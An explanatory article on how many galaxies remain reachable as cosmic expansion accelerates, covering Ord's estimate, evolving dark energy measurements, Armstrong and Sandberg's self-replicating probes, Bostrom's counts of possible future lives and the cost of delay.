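# The number of galaxies reachable before cosmic expansion puts them out of reach

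## How expansion limits reach, and Toby Ord's estimate of 20 billion galaxies

The expansion of space is speeding up, so distant enough galaxies recede too fast for anything leaving Earth today to reach them, even light. Only a finite number of galaxies remain within reach, and that number falls over time. Writers on humanity's long-term future treat it as an upper bound on the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilization could use. Published values run from about 0.1 billion to about 20 billion galaxies, depending mostly on how fast the craft travel. The highest figure, from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, assumes travel at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord worked out which parts of the universe can still affect one another and counted the galaxies that Earth can still affect.

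### Distance in an expanding space

Galaxies recede from the Milky Way at a speed v proportional to their distance D, so v = HD, where H, the Hubble parameter, measures the rate of expansion. The usual explanation is that the space between galaxies stretches and carries them apart, like marks on a rubber band. The scale factor, a(t), gives the size of space at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now and was 1/2 when distant galaxies were half as far apart as they are today.

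Cosmic expansion does not pull apart things that a force holds together, such as atoms, planets and single galaxies. Gravity also holds the Milky Way to the other 54 members of the Local Group, so those galaxies stay within reach indefinitely. Expansion is carrying everything outside the group away from us.

Since these distances keep changing, cosmologists often divide them by the scale factor to get the comoving distance. Two galaxy groups that are a billion light years apart today will be two billion apart when a = 2, but their comoving distance will still be one billion. Galaxies stay nearly fixed in comoving coordinates, so which ones we can reach depends on how much comoving distance light can cover.

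In a short time dt, light moves a distance c dt through the space around it. On the grid this counts as only c dt / a(t), so light makes slower and slower progress as space grows. Adding up all the steps from now on gives the greatest comoving distance that light leaving Earth today can cover:

r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity.

Whether r is finite depends on how a(t) grows. In a universe containing only matter, a(t) grows as the two-thirds power of time, and the sum grows as the cube root of time, without limit. In Lambda-CDM, the standard model of cosmology, dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density, and expansion approaches an exponential in which distances double every 12 billion years. If expansion were already exactly exponential, light would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the next 12 billion years, then half as much in each 12-billion-year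 period as in the one before, and the total would never pass 17.3 billion.

The true limit is a little lower, because matter still makes up almost a third of the universe's energy and the Hubble parameter has not yet settled to its final value. Written in terms of a, the integral is

r = (c/H₀) ∫ da / (a² √(Ω_M a⁻³ + Ω_Λ)), from a = 1 to infinity.

Here H₀ is the Hubble parameter today, and Ω_M and Ω_Λ are the shares of matter and dark energy. Ord uses 0.308 and 0.692, with c/H₀ equal to 14.4 billion light years. The integral is about 1.146, so r is about 16.5 billion light years. Ord's formula also includes radiation, which is now negligible. *Cosmological horizons*, a teaching paper by Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), gives 16.59 billion light years using slightly different inputs. This is the difference between the 63.69 billion light years that light can travel in all of time and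 the 47.10 billion it has had time to travel so far.

Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. They normally define it as the distance beyond which events happening now will never become visible from Earth. Defining it by what we can reach from Earth gives the same sphere, but Ord thinks the usual definition has obscured the boundary's importance. He proposes the name "affectable universe" for what lies inside.

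### Galaxies that recede faster than light

Galaxies 14.4 billion light years away are receding at the speed of light. The affectable universe extends about two billion light years further, and this outer shell holds roughly a third of its volume, so about one in three of the galaxies that light could still reach is already receding faster than light. This breaks no law of physics, because the recession comes from space expanding, not from galaxies moving through it.

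A galaxy 15 billion light years away recedes at about 1.04 times the speed of light, so the gap between it and a beam of light that leaves Earth for it today widens at first. But the Hubble parameter, H, falls even while expansion accelerates. Davis (2025) explains in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* that this is because H is the growth rate of space divided by the size of space, and the size is increasing faster. The distance at which galaxies recede at light speed therefore grows, from 14.4 billion light years now towards 17.3 billion. Once that distance exceeds the gap between the beam and the galaxy, the gap starts to shrink. If the galaxy is more than 16.5 billion light years away today, the gap never starts to shrink.

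Astronomers can identify these galaxies by redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched their light. According to Davis, galaxies at a redshift of about 1.45 are now receding at the speed of light, and those at about 1.8 are just now crossing the event horizon. Telescopes routinely detect much more distant objects. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years because light that set out early covered more comoving distance per year when space was smaller. That light has already covered nearly three quarters of the comoving distance it ever will.

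Volume scales with the cube of the radius, and (16.5/46.4)³ is about 0.045, so fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies in the observable universe are still affectable. We see the rest only as they were long ago, and nothing sent now will reach them. The radius of the affectable sphere also shrinks by about one light year each year.

### From a volume to a number of galaxies

To turn the sphere into a count, Ord takes a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic mega-light-year (a cube a million light years on each side), from a 2016 study by the astronomer Christopher Conselice and colleagues. A single average is good enough here because matter is spread fairly evenly over distances above about 300 million light years. The sum is short:

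(4/3)π × (16,500)³ ≈ 1.88 × 10¹³ cubic mega-light-years, and 1.88 × 10¹³ × 0.0009 ≈ 17 billion galaxies.

Ord reports 17.5 billion galaxies, which would follow from an unrounded density of about 0.00093. He then rounds this up to 20 billion "to reflect the uncertainty".

Within Lambda-CDM, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the density of galaxies. Increasing the radius from 16.5 to 16.59 billion light years changes the volume by less than 2 percent, but the density depends on what counts as a galaxy. Small, faint galaxies are hard to detect, and surveys may find many more of them. Ord points out that this would raise the count and make the average galaxy less impressive, which is a good reason not to rely on the number of galaxies for its own sake. For example, finding twice as many dwarf galaxies would double the count but add few stars.

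The same 2016 study is the origin of the popular claim that the observable universe holds two trillion galaxies. Ord's density gives only about 400 billion for the same region. The study's number is larger because the further out Conselice and colleagues looked, the earlier the period in which they counted, and there were more galaxies then, many of which have since merged. For a traveller setting out now, the relevant number is how many exist today, so 4.5 percent of two trillion, or 90 billion, overestimates how many are within reach.

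For the same reason, revisions to the two trillion that concern faint galaxies in the early universe do not affect Ord's figure, but a new census of small nearby galaxies would. Large maps do not necessarily provide such a census. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars (EarthSky, 2026), but it measures selected targets that are bright enough for its spectrographs.

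Stars are arguably a better unit than galaxies. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. Divided among 20 billion galaxies, that is 50 billion to 5 trillion stars per galaxy. The Milky Way, a large galaxy, has perhaps 100 to 400 billion, so the lower end looks more likely. Counting stars still leaves out most matter, because dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 percent of it. No one knows whether the dark matter or the gas could be used.

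### If dark energy is not constant

All of this assumes that dark energy keeps the same density forever. Ord states this assumption and classifies the alternatives by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The density is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor, which measures how much space has expanded. If w = −1, the density is constant, as in Lambda-CDM. If w is higher, the density falls as space expands.

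The critical value of w is −1/3. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating, though more slowly than an exponential, and light still covers only a finite comoving distance. At −1/3 or above, the integral for r diverges and there is no limit on the number of galaxies within reach. A textbook treatment, *An Introduction into the Theory of Cosmological Structure Formation* (2012), gives the same thresholds. Below −1, dark energy grows denser with time, and expansion tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms before the scale factor becomes infinite at a finite date. This scenario is called the Big Rip.

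Even without crossing a threshold, w has a strong effect on the count. Here is what the integral gives for other constant values, with Ord's remaining parameters and his density of galaxies unchanged:

| Constant w | Radius (billion light years) | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 11 billion |
| −1 | 16.5 | 17 billion |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 28 billion |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 50 billion |
| −1/3 or above | no limit | no limit |

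When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 percent of −1. That uncertainty alone allows for anywhere from 11 to 28 billion reachable galaxies, a wider range than his rounding suggests. An earlier paper, *Scalar Field as Dark Energy Accelerating Expansion of the Universe* (2008), likewise found that w was the main source of uncertainty in the event horizon.

Measurements that assume a constant w still agree with −1, but the recent challenge to Lambda-CDM comes from fits that let w change. Most use the formula w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), in which w₀ is the value today and w_a sets how fast it varies. The fits use three main kinds of data. Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarfs, have a nearly standard brightness, so their distance can be worked out from how dim they look. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing in the distribution of galaxies, which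 serves as a ruler. The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, fixes the starting conditions.

In March 2025 the DESI collaboration published measurements of the galaxy ruler that fitted an evolving dark energy better than a constant one. Akarsu, Caruana and colleagues (2026), in *CPL dark energy*, give the strength of the evidence as 3.1 sigma for DESI with the microwave background, and 2.8 to 4.2 sigma with one or another supernova sample added. (If dark energy were really constant, chance would produce a 3-sigma discrepancy about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they speak of a discovery.)

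The top of that range, 4.2 sigma, depended on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, as *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) recounts. It fell to 3.2 sigma when astronomers recalibrated the brightness of those supernovae. With newer microwave-background data, two of the three supernova samples now give less than 3 sigma, according to *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis from the South Pole Telescope.

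The Dark Energy Survey's full dataset also gives weak evidence that dark energy changes over time. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found a 2.2-sigma departure from a cosmological constant using only the survey's data, and 3.0 sigma after adding DESI and the microwave background. When they left out each type of data in turn, the result stayed between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma (2.6 without any supernovae), always with w above −1 today and lower in the past. Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results* called the survey's findings closest to Lambda-CDM, while Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) said the final results "don't quite fit the leading theory". Both descriptions are defensible, because the survey's lensing and clustering data differ from a constant by only 1.0 sigma, and the discrepancy grows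 as other measurements are added.

Two further results from autumn 2026 give some support to evolving dark energy. In September a team led from the University of Queensland released a catalogue of 2,884 type Ia supernovae, which *A New Catalog of Close to 3,000 Supernova Challenges Theories* (Williams, 2026) describes as the largest so far. The catalogue also indicates that dark energy is changing, according to *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026). *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (Mukherjee and More, 2026) reports a 2.4 sigma signal with gravitational lensing included, but attributes it mainly to the distance measurements rather than the lensing. These studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent measurements would provide.

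In 2025 a group at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical claim that acceleration has already ended. They argued that type Ia supernovae from younger stars are fainter than astronomers had allowed for, and that correcting for this shows the expansion is slowing down. The DESI and microwave-background data without supernovae lend this some support. Akarsu and colleagues calculate that the central values from those data put the end of acceleration at a redshift of about 0.07, roughly a billion years ago. But DESI's measurement includes no galaxies that close to us, and the uncertainty allows for a universe that is still accelerating. Fits that keep the usual supernova corrections indicate that it is. Acceleration today requires w₀ below about −0.48 if dark energy makes up 69 percent of the total, and Abbott and colleagues find −0.82 ± 0.05 from all their data together.

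The effect of evolving dark energy on Ord's number is harder to predict, because the count depends on future expansion, and light needs nearly 30 billion years to reach half of the affectable galaxies. In an extrapolation of the fit from Abbott and colleagues, with w₀ = −0.82 and w_a = −0.63, w rises past −1/3 when a is about 1.8 and keeps rising. Akarsu and colleagues extrapolate the DESI fits with supernovae in the same way and find that acceleration ends at a = 1.2 to 1.7, within about ten billion years. In these extrapolations, dark energy then fades and matter dominates, so the event horizon disappears and light's reach grows as the cube root of time. No galaxy would be permanently out of range, but once matter dominated, each doubling of the distance would take about eight times as long as the one before.

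That outcome comes more from the formula than from the data. Akarsu and colleagues compare it with another formula that has the same value and slope today but returns to w₀ in the distant future. Under that formula, with w₀ at −0.82, acceleration would continue forever and the horizon would remain. No published paper appears to recompute the horizon's radius for the DESI fits, and the result would depend mostly on the choice of formula.

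In some models, the universe may instead collapse, which would make reach finite again because time would run out. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted a particular kind of energy field to the data and found a 93.8 percent preference for a future that may end this way. *ΛCDM* (2025) points out a reason to distrust the extrapolated fits, which imply that dark energy appears and disappears rather suddenly and that we happen to live just after that.

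Even without a horizon, a civilization would not have unlimited resources. Ord notes that most matter may have decayed before anyone reached the farthest galaxies, and that other civilizations would eventually occupy the surrounding territory. The next DESI results, expected in 2027 according to *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets* (2025), should show whether the evidence for a changing w keeps weakening. But they will describe only the past, when a was less than 1, while the number of reachable galaxies depends on future expansion.

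## How many galaxies Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could settle

Ord's 20 billion galaxies are the ones that light could reach. A craft that settles a galaxy has to travel more slowly than light, survive the trip and stop at the far end. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how many galaxies such craft could reach from the Solar System and how much energy the launches would take. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than it looks, so they needed only a workable design. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task they can do.

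### The replicator and its rocket

Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending a small machine that builds everything else on arrival, including copies of itself, because sending a fleet of settlers would take far too many resources. They call this payload the replicator, and the whole craft, including its rocket and fuel, the probe.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate the replicator's mass from nature. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn uses sunlight to build a large structure that makes more acorns. A replicator would probably land on an asteroid and have to extract materials from rock, which is harder, so they allow it 30 grams, including manipulator arms and an AI to run it. Its instructions would need little mass, since a few grams of DNA could hold all the data in the human world as of about 2011. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas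 designed in 1980 using much more conservative technology.

A fixed launcher, such as a magnetic coilgun, can bring the probe up to speed, but the probe has to carry its own brakes. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it needs:

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) / (u/c)]

Here m₀ is the mass of the probe, m₁ the mass of the replicator, v the speed it must lose and u the effective speed of the exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 0.567c for antimatter, 0.0843c for fusion and 0.0397c for fission. Because u is inside an exponential, the mass rises very steeply with speed. Stopping 30 grams from 50 percent of light speed takes a fission probe of 31 tons. From 80 percent it takes 32 million tons, and from 99 percent more than the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair fission rockets with a speed of 50 percent, fusion with 80 percent and antimatter with 99 percent. They also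 consider a probe with no main rocket, launched at 99 percent, which relies on cosmic expansion to slow it down.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their claim to be conservative may be weakest for fission. They assume that the rocket releases 90 percent of the theoretical maximum energy, while current reactor designs could manage a little over 50 percent. At 50 percent, the equation gives a probe of about 3,400 tons instead of 31. They reply that they have ignored the slowing effect of expansion and ways of braking without fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

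Expansion alone slows a probe enough to answer much of the objection. A probe launched at half the speed of light will be passing galaxies at only 28 percent of the speed of light once space has doubled in size, about 11 billion years from now. Stopping from that speed takes a fission probe of about 40 kilograms, or 450 kilograms with the less efficient reactor. More than 60 percent of the galaxies the probe can reach are at least as far away as those it will be passing then, so the problem mainly concerns the nearer ones.

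If the probe without a rocket were launched at 99 percent of light speed, it would still be moving at over a tenth of light speed on arrival at more than 99 percent of its targets. It would need a magnetic sail or something similar to stop at almost all of them.

### Spare probes against dust

At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an unshielded one, folded up to a cross-section of one square centimetre, that can survive a grenade blast of about 800 kilojoules. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. For one probe to get through on average, the number to launch is

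N = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies at 99 percent of light speed, they get about 31 and round it up to 40. For the slower probes they send two to each galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design. They write that if large grains were ten times as common, "reaching outside the local group would become problematic", but this seems too pessimistic by their own formula. With ten times the dust, a galaxy 330 million light years away would still need only two or three probes, one ten times further away about 5,000, and the farthest about 10¹⁵. More dust would therefore greatly shrink the reachable region, but not to the Local Group alone. The formula also keeps the dust at today's density, although expansion will thin it out during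 the journey.

Dust is a separate problem inside the Milky Way, where it is much denser. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that launching directly from the Sun may not work, and suggest staging points several thousand light years outside the galaxy. In *Space races*, a follow-up on how fast such craft could go, Sandberg (2018) mentions newer evidence that interstellar space contains more heavy grains than the standard models allow. But a heavier probe can survive bigger impacts, and braking often requires a heavy probe anyway. Interstellar gas also limits speed, because it would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed.

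### Mercury and the six hours

A Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun, would power the launches. Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart for the material. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

Dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the energy they collect goes to launching rock into space, where automated factories turn it into more collectors, which power more mining. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Growth is exponential, so dismantling the planet takes just over 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

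The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm turns a third of this into useful power and the launchers turn half of that into motion, which leaves about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts to accelerate the probes. In the fusion case, each 15-ton probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules to reach 80 percent of light speed. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. At the available power, the launches take 21,600 seconds, the six hours in the paper's title.

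| Rocket | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies | Energy (joules) | Time with 30 g replicator | Time with 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of c | 35 tons | 116 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 15 tons | 762 million | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
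| None | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 9.05 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours do not include the three decades of construction. Overcoming Mercury's gravity alone takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, more than any of the launch programmes requires. The six-hour figure is also very sensitive to the choice of rocket. Sandberg later used a fusion exhaust speed of 0.119c, which would reduce the probe's mass to about 300 kilograms and the six hours to about seven minutes.

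The replicator is the most speculative part, since nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can start an industrial civilization from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg address this in the last column of the table, which assumes a 500-ton replicator. That is 17 million times heavier, so the times are longer by the same factor, but even 11,400 years is very short by cosmic standards.

That answer works for energy but not always for materials. A fission fleet carrying 500-ton replicators would need over 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium, about 40,000 times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. They say a civilization could aim at clusters of galaxies and spread out from there, which might cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but the fission fleet would still be far short of uranium.

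### Coasting and re-accelerating

This engineering affects how many galaxies are within range only through the launch speed. The galaxy counts come from calculating how far a probe gets if it coasts all the way after launch.

A coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, even with almost no drag, because galaxies farther along its path are receding faster in the direction it is going. Its momentum relative to them falls in proportion to 1/a, where a is the scale factor. Light loses momentum in the same way, but as redshift, because its speed cannot change.

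Slower probes lose a larger share of their speed as space expands. By the time space has doubled in size, a probe that left at 99 percent of light speed is still moving at 96 percent, while one that left at 50 percent has slowed to 28 percent. The slower probe covers only 4.0 billion light years (1.24 billion parsecs) in total, about a quarter of the distance light can cover.

Ord considers craft that maintain their speed, either with continuous thrust or by stopping along the way and launching again. A craft that averages a fraction F of light speed covers a fraction F of the distance light can, and so reaches F³ of the volume. At half the speed of light, it reaches 8.25 billion light years (2.5 billion parsecs), twice the coasting distance and about eight times the volume. Part of that gain comes from Ord's more recent values for the expansion rate and the amount of dark energy. Sandberg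 made the comparison with a single set of values and got 7.7 billion light years, or about seven times the coasting volume.

The table applies Sandberg's limit for light, 15.4 billion light years, to all three speeds, and keeps the galaxy density of the 2013 paper.

| Speed | Coasting distance (billion light years) | Galaxies | Re-accelerating distance (billion light years) | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
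| 50% of c | 4.0 | 0.12 billion | 7.7 | 0.8 billion |
| 80% of c | 7.6 | 0.76 billion | 12.3 | 3.2 billion |
| 99% of c | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 15.2 | 6.1 billion |

A probe needs very few stops. At half the speed of light, stopping once every billion years gives it a reach of 7.5 billion light years, which is nearly the full benefit of stopping. The probe would need to find material at each stop and build a new launcher, but it would only have to relaunch enough probes for one to survive the next leg.

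Armstrong and Sandberg preferred to send probes straight to every target, because reaching a distant galaxy takes no more resources than reaching a near one, only more time. This is reasonable at 99 percent of light speed, but at 50 percent it misses most of the reachable galaxies. If every settled galaxy launched probes of its own, a civilization limited to fission rockets could eventually reach something like 800 million galaxies, rather than the 116 million in the 2013 count.

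### From 4 billion galaxies to 17 billion

The fastest coasting probes reach 4.13 billion galaxies, while Ord calculates about 17 billion before rounding up. Differences in distance and galaxy density together account for the whole gap.

Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light years is 1.24 times the 13.3 billion that the probes cover, which makes the volume 1.9 times as large. Ord's radius is for light and the other is for a coasting probe, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in volume. The remaining factor of about 1.24 comes from the cosmological measurements, because Armstrong and Sandberg used a faster present-day expansion rate and slightly more dark energy, both of which reduce how far anything can travel.

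The other factor, 2.2, comes from the density of galaxies. The counts in the 2013 table imply about 0.00042 galaxies per cubic mega-light-year, while Ord's figure is 0.0009. (Armstrong and Sandberg state inputs of 170 billion galaxies in 1.3 × 10³¹ cubic parsecs, which give a density about 10 percent lower than their table implies and would reduce 4.13 billion to 3.75 billion.) Multiplying 4.13 billion by 1.9 and 2.2 gives about 17 billion.

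Only the distance factor reflects a real difference in resources, because Armstrong and Sandberg counted "bright" galaxies, while Ord's density includes many fainter ones with relatively few stars. A probe coasting at 99 percent of light speed could reach a little over half as much matter as Ord's upper limit allows.

### From galaxies to stars and lives

Arguments about the long-term future usually use a number of lives rather than a number of galaxies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known conversion from galaxies to lives in *Cognitive Superpowers*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) about what a superintelligent AI could achieve if nothing opposed it. He uses the conversion to show how much would be at stake, and assumes that there are no other civilizations.

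Bostrom starts with estimates that probes could reach 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at 50 percent of light speed and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 percent. These figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts for coasting probes, assuming about 50 billion stars per galaxy, which is at the low end of Ord's estimates.

For biological lives, he supposes that 10 percent of stars have a planet that is or could become habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet, or 2 × 10³⁵ across 2 × 10¹⁹ planets, which he reports as about 10³⁵. He thinks the total might be 10⁴³ if people lived inside large rotating space habitats instead of on planets.

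The larger figure, 10⁵⁸, is for emulations, which are minds that run on computers as detailed simulations of human brains:

- A swarm of collectors around a star like the Sun captures about 10²⁶ watts, which could power 10⁴⁷ operations per second.
- About 10²⁰ stars give 10⁶⁷ operations per second.
- A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, so the total is 10⁸⁵ operations.
- One emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 10²⁷ for a life of 100 years.
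- Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives.

The arithmetic is correct. Without rounding at each step, the answer is about 6 × 10⁵⁷, or 2 × 10⁵⁶ with the slower probes. Some of the inputs look odd separately but are reasonable together. For example, 10¹⁸ seconds is about three times the Sun's lifetime and 10²⁶ watts is about a quarter of its output, so their product is close to the total energy the Sun will radiate.

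The computing step is shakier. At 10⁴⁷ operations per second, each operation uses 10⁻²¹ joules, which is about the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 100 degrees above absolute zero (Landauer's limit). An arithmetic operation on long numbers normally erases many bits, so the 10⁴⁷ operations a star can power may be smaller than the 10¹⁸ a brain needs. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, assumes only 10⁴² operations per second per star, but also only 10¹⁶ per mind and twice as many stars. Bostrom's steps give about 10⁵⁵ lives with these numbers.

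Bostrom calls his figure a lower bound, and waiting could raise it because Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature and space is getting colder. Ord calculates that the background temperature will stop falling in about 1.4 trillion years, at 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. In principle, the same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as much computation as at today's background temperature. He treats this as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build a computer that works reliably at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting helps at all. Ord also notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy.

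| Input | Bostrom's value | Alternative | Effect on the number of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 99% of c | 50% of c, coasting | 36 times fewer |
| Launch speed | 99% of c | light speed, Ord's radius | 1.9 times more |
| Stars per galaxy | 50 billion | 5 trillion (Ord's upper end) | 100 times more |
| Operations per second per star | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴² (Arbital) | 100,000 times fewer |
| Operations per second per mind | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ (Arbital) | 100 times more |
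| When the computing happens | while stars shine | after 1.4 trillion years | up to 10³⁰ times more |
| Kind of life | emulations | people on planets | 10²³ times fewer |

The reachable volume is among the least uncertain of these inputs. Going from the slowest coasting probe in the 2013 paper to a beam of light changes the total by a factor of less than 100, while the choice between planets and computers changes it by a factor of 10²³. This assumes that intergalactic travel is possible. If dust or some other obstacle kept everyone in the Local Group, there would be only about 10¹² stars to use, and every total would fall by a factor of about 100 million.

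Lives also may not be the right thing to count. After the forum LessWrong reprinted Bostrom's passage in 2026 as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, one reader objected that the calculation relies on separate, short-lived, human-like individuals. Digital minds might be copyable and practically immortal, or live in swarms where no individual matters much by itself. In that case, 10⁵⁸ human lifetimes would be a poor measure of the future's value.

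Bostrom's two figures are for how many lives there could be if everything went well. Newberry describes them in *How many lives does the future hold* as perhaps the closest thing to an earlier estimate of the expected number of future lives, but they are not expected values because they leave out the chance that humanity dies out or never leaves the Solar System.

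## What a year of delay costs, from Bostrom to Ord

If the universe could hold so many lives, every year before anyone settles it looks like an enormous waste. Bostrom (2003) put a number on this in *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper he wrote eleven years before *Superintelligence*. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
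- Each star could power 10⁴² operations per second (a hundred-thousandth of the figure he used in 2014), which makes 10⁵⁵ in total.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time.
- If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. That is 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom supposes instead that 10 billion biological humans live around each star. The loss is then about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second of delay, which he gives as "over 10¹³". He sets aside a much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumes uses of energy far beyond any known technology.

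Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should take this as a reason to be careful, although it seems to be an overwhelming reason to hurry. A delay of a few decades would lose a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) would lose nearly all of it. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

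Bostrom does not show the calculation, but 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion. If stars stayed useful for 10¹⁸ seconds, as he assumed in 2014, the same percentage point would be worth a delay of about 300 million years. He thinks the conclusion also holds for many non-utilitarians, as long as they add up the value of separate lives and do not discount the future too heavily.

### One part in five billion

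Ord calculates a different cost of delay, which comes from the expansion of space. Light leaving a year from now will reach one light year less far than light leaving today, out of a total of 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is three times as large:

3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in 5 billion. With about 17 billion galaxies within reach, that is roughly three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. These are averages, because the galaxies in a group or cluster all pass out of reach at about the same time.

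Longer delays cost more, as Ord's table shows. The last column gives the same integral with less rounding.

| Delay | Share of galaxies lost (Ord) | With less rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 17% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 83% |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but the Local Group |

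After about 150 billion years, even light could not cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours, leaving only 55 galaxies reachable out of 20 billion. Other calculations that Ord cites give 100 or 175 billion years. Slower craft lose access sooner, but even at 2 percent of light speed, the Local Group does not become isolated for about 80 billion years.

The percentages for shorter delays are nearly the same for any craft that can maintain a speed above 2 percent of light speed, and they are similar for coasting probes. For Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest design, launched at half the speed of light, the yearly loss is about one part in 6 billion. These probes can reach only 116 million galaxies, so they lose about one galaxy for every 50 years of delay.

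Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that these losses do not justify "a grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the share of the future that is lost. Almost any improvement is worth waiting for. For example, if a thousand years of research raised the launch speed of coasting probes from 80 to 99 percent of light speed, the probes could reach five times as many galaxies. About 0.00002 percent of the reachable galaxies would be lost during the wait.

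### Wasted starlight and lost galaxies

Bostrom's and Ord's figures measure different losses. Bostrom counts the lives that unused starlight could have supported, which would be lost even if space were not expanding. Expansion barely affects his number because the whole Virgo Supercluster will stay within light's reach for more than 80 billion years. Ord counts the galaxies that move out of range, whether or not their stars are still shining.

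Which loss is the larger share of the future depends on how long starlight is useful. If it is useful for a billion years, each year of delay wastes a billionth of it, about five times Ord's fraction. If it is useful for 10¹⁸ seconds, each year wastes one part in 32 billion, about a sixth of Ord's fraction.

Starlight matters less if a civilization can get its energy by dropping matter into black holes, which releases more than 50 times as much energy as stars release from the same mass. Such a civilization could miss all the light that stars will ever give off and lose less than 2 percent of its potential energy, but it could not get back a galaxy that had moved out of reach.

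If we count only the galaxies lost to delay, reducing existential risk by one percentage point makes up for a delay of about 50 million years when humanity is otherwise almost certain to survive. If the chance of survival is only 50 percent, the same reduction raises the expected number of settled galaxies by 2 percent, so it makes up for a delay of about 100 million years.

### The risk of waiting

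These exchange rates measure how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify. They do not show that delay reduces risk, and waiting is dangerous if a catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

Ord estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 per century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He argues that the risk must be low because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the risk were 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion.

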